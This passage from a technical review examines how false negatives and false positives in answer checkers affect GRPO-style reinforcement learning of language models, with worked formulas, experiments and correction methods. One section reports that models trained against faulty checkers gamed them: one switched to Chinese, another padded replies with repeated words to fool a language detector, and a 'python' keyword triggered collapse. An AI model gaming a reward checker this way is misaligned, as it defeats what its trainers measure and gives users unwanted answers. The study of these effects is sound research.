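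Difficult mathematics therefore did not cause most of the failures. Math-Verify's default setting would accept an expression and reject the same expression followed by a period. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer that it could read, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the pairs. The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on half of the pairs, so identifying the checker requires naming the setting as well as the library.

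The simple string program did better than Math-Verify, which is surprising because Huang and colleagues had found the opposite for a checker that mostly matches strings. The mix of rewrites explains much of the string program's lead, since about half of the pairs tested spaces and punctuation. Xin's figures imply that Math-Verify's default setting accepts about 97% of the remaining pairs and the string program about 95%. Xin points out that models do not produce these variants in the same proportions as the audit. The audit also included no training runs.

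*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) describes a similar defect in a checker for geometry problems. The checker failed to remove a typeset degree mark, so it rejected 62° when the reference was 62. Fixing this changed only 237 of 57,600 verdicts (0.4%), all from incorrect to correct, but the faulty checker had already supplied the rewards for several of the trained models.

### When rejections are random

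The simplest theory assumes that a checker's errors are random, so that every correct response has the same chance of rejection. Let a be the false positive rate, b the false negative rate and p the share of correct responses in a large rollout group. A correct response then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The group's mean reward is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, which equals a + Jp, where J = 1 − a − b. Subtracting this mean gives the average advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

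- correct responses: (1 − b) − (a + Jp) = J(1 − p)
- wrong responses: a − (a + Jp) = −Jp

With a perfect checker, these would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J, which Gupta and Joshi use to measure the harm from a checker's errors.

Suppose a checker randomly rejects 40% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, so J is 0.6. If half of the responses are correct, the average reward relative to the group mean is +0.3 for correct responses and −0.3 for wrong ones, instead of +0.5 and −0.5. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which falls from 0.50 to 0.46, so the average advantages are +0.65 and −0.65 instead of +1 and −1. The training signal is 65% of its full strength in this case, 76% when a tenth of the responses are correct, and 36% when nine tenths are, so random rejections slow learning most on questions that the model has nearly mastered.

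Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, conclude from a mathematical model of GRPO that random errors change the speed of training but not its final result, as long as J is above zero. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Their formulas also imply a larger delay late in training, when cutting a small remaining error rate to a hundredth takes about ten times as many steps with a perfect checker but about a hundred times as many with random false negatives.

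The delay matters because real training runs have a fixed length. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs and reversed some of the test results at random. After 1,410 steps, accuracy had risen from 12.8% to 20.8% with correct rewards, but only to 16.0% when the checker rejected 70% of correct programs. When it instead accepted 70% of wrong programs, which gives the same J of 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6%.

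Random errors can also lower the accuracy that training eventually reaches. Many trainers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original state. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that when errors weaken the reward signal, training with this penalty levels off at a lower accuracy, however long it continues, because the penalty stays as strong as before.

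Small error rates seem to do little harm. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), randomly rejecting 5% of correct answers lowered a small model's average over six benchmarks from 48.4 to 48.2, and rejecting 10% lowered it to 47.8. Accepting 10% of wrong answers instead lowered it to 46.8. But *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false negatives did more damage than false positives in small Qwen models trained on school mathematics, and that sampling more responses per question did not close the gap in accuracy, contrary to the idea that computing power can make up for a poor checker.

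### Why rejected wordings are not random

When a checker rejects answers for their wording, the false negative rate differs from one response to the next. Suppose half of the responses in a large group are correct, and the checker rejects the 40% of correct responses that use a full sentence. The average false negative rate is again 40%. If the rejections were random, correct full sentences and correct short answers would both have an average advantage of +0.65. When the checker rejects by wording, every correct short answer gets +1.53 and every correct full sentence gets −0.65, the same as a wrong answer. The average over all correct answers is still +0.65, but training now also moves the model away from full sentences, as in the earlier example of four responses.

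As full sentences become rarer, the checker rejects fewer correct answers and J rises towards 1, whereas random rejections persist.

The model can adapt like this only if some responses in the group use the accepted wording. If the checker rejects 40% of correct responses at random, a group of eight correct responses has a 0.07% chance of all being rejected. But if the model words its answers to a question the same way each time, the checker may accept or reject all eight together. In the extreme case, it rejects every response to 40% of the questions, and the model learns nothing from those questions.

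Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly the checker's errors cluster in 24,998 groups of eight responses that a small Qwen model wrote to mathematics questions. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight responses then provide as much information about the checker's errors as about 1.7 independent responses (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)). The correlation was near zero for answers with text units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and between 0.66 and 0.69 for intervals and roots.

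These figures probably overstate how much of the clustering comes from wording. Xin calculated them from the checkers' verdicts rather than the human labels collected for another part of the paper, and did not separate shared phrasing from shared difficulty. Responses to a hard question tend to fail together whatever their wording, so the correlation does not show that errors are dependent once the question is fixed, which is the assumption that matters for J.

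In the same data, wording seems to matter little for short mathematical answers. Exact string matching rewarded 24.7% of the responses and the most lenient of the four rule sets rewarded 26.3%, so exact matching missed about 6% of the answers that the most lenient rules accepted. Any two rule sets differed on the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of the groups.

### Making a checker reject one format or language

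Egashira and colleagues tested systematic rejection on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer, so they could add errors to a perfect checker and still track the model's true accuracy. They trained two models, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and OLMo3 with 7 billion, for 500 steps with four responses per question.

In one condition, the checker rejected correct answers at random. In others, it rejected correct responses either for containing the LaTeX mark that opens a displayed formula or for lacking it. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums.

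| Errors added to the checker | Qwen3 (%) | OLMo3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with the mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without the mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |

None of these errors lowered Qwen3's score by more than 1.5 points. Egashira and colleagues conclude that false negatives, whether random or systematic, delay training but lead to similar final accuracy. This conclusion fits Qwen3 better than OLMo3, which lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of the correct answers at random and 8.9 points when it had to use the mark. OLMo3 might have caught up with more training, but it had not after 500 steps.

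The team then made the checker reject every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but both models found a way around it and learned arithmetic after a longer delay. Qwen3 switched to Chinese, and OLMo3 filled its responses with repeated English words that misled the language detector. A user who asks a question in English would not want either kind of answer.

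False positives were far more damaging than false negatives in these experiments. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", Qwen3's accuracy fell to 0.6%. False negatives can make the damage from false positives worse. In one test, the checker rejected responses in English and also accepted wrong answers that contained "Certainly". Qwen3 was only delayed, because it seldom wrote the word when answering in Chinese, but OLMo3 collapsed completely.

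None of the experiments with false negatives alone produced a plateau, in which accuracy stops improving too early. Egashira and colleagues argue that a plateau would occur if a checker rejected every answer in a subject, because the model would have nothing to learn from in that subject. Gupta and Joshi's survey lists this as a finding, but Egashira's team did not test it.

### Correcting for a known rejection rate

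*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the update instead of the checker. Its backward correction removes the average effect of both kinds of error by replacing each reward r with (r − a)/J, which follows from the expected rewards above. If the checker rejects 40% of correct answers at random and accepts no wrong ones, an accepted answer counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67. A correct answer then earns 0.6 × 1.67 = 1 on average, as it should. GRPO would cancel this rescaling when it divides by the standard deviation, so the correction has to come afterwards.

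Their forward correction needs only the false negative rate, b. It reweights responses so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with correct rewards. One way is to give accepted responses a weight of b and rejected ones −(1 − b). If b is 0.4, these weights are +0.4 and −0.6. Correct responses are accepted 60% of the time, so their average weight is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Training therefore pushes down only the wrong responses, and the probability they lose goes to correct ones.

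Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi). TinyV uses a similar model to overturn rejections.

The balance between +0.4 and −0.6 holds only if rejections are random. If they depend on wording, an accepted wording always gets +0.4 and a rejected one always gets −0.6, the same as a wrong answer. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that training reached 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it in an experiment where rejection depended on format. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. If that is right, the correction may have helped by speeding up training, including the shift to the accepted format.

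The uncorrected result is much worse than one would expect from the arithmetic experiments, where models usually adapted to a rejected format with little or no loss. Gupta and Joshi also report damage outside mathematics. A small Llama model trained with uncorrected errors fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on a test of science questions. With real checkers, however, the two corrections improved on training with the rules by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. This gain is close to TinyV's and suggests that the artificial errors were more severe than those of ordinary checkers in mathematics.

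### How quickly a model can learn the expected wording

One reading of this evidence is that the penalty for wording does little harm, because a model soon learns what the checker accepts. The other is that the model uses part of its training to learn phrasing, learns nothing from some hard questions and expresses itself in less varied ways. Either can be right, depending on how often the model already uses an accepted wording and whether a change in wording that works for one question also works for the next.

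For the first condition, the table gives the probability that at least one response in a group of 16 earns a reward.

| Correct responses | Share of these in an accepted wording | Chance of at least one reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 78% |
| 10% | 100% | 81% |
| 10% | 10% | 15% |

On an easy question, at least one response in a group usually has the accepted wording, even if the model seldom uses it. If only one response earns the reward, its advantage is +3.87, so the model can quickly learn to use that wording. Training works about as well on a hard question if the checker accepts every wording. But when the question is hard and the accepted wording is rare, 85% of the groups contain no rewarded response, and the model learns nothing from the few correct responses in them.

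False negatives may also be more common on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. This evidence is indirect because the judge worked without reference answers and the study involved no reinforcement learning, but it fits the lower recall that Huang and colleagues found for stronger models.

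The second condition supports the mild reading when a single habit gets correct answers accepted on every question, such as boxing the answer, omitting units or dropping a formatting mark. The models in the arithmetic experiments needed to learn only one such habit. When answers are in prose, the expected wording can change from one question to the next, so the penalties continue throughout training. No experiment has yet trained a model with this kind of rejection and measured its true accuracy.

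In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, training reduces variety even with a perfect checker, because it concentrates on the correct approach that was most common at the start. An approach grows only if its share of the correct responses exceeds the sum of all the squared shares. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that sum is 0.38, so the first approach grows and the other two shrink. If wordings behave the same way, training with a perfect checker would also reduce their variety. A faulty checker changes which wording becomes dominant, and may favor one that was rare or unnatural for the model.

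Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen. This probably makes the penalty look milder than it is, since mathematical answers have fewer wordings than prose and Qwen models can improve on mathematics even with meaningless rewards. In one study the survey cites, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Another found that a Qwen model scored 72.0% on that benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed.
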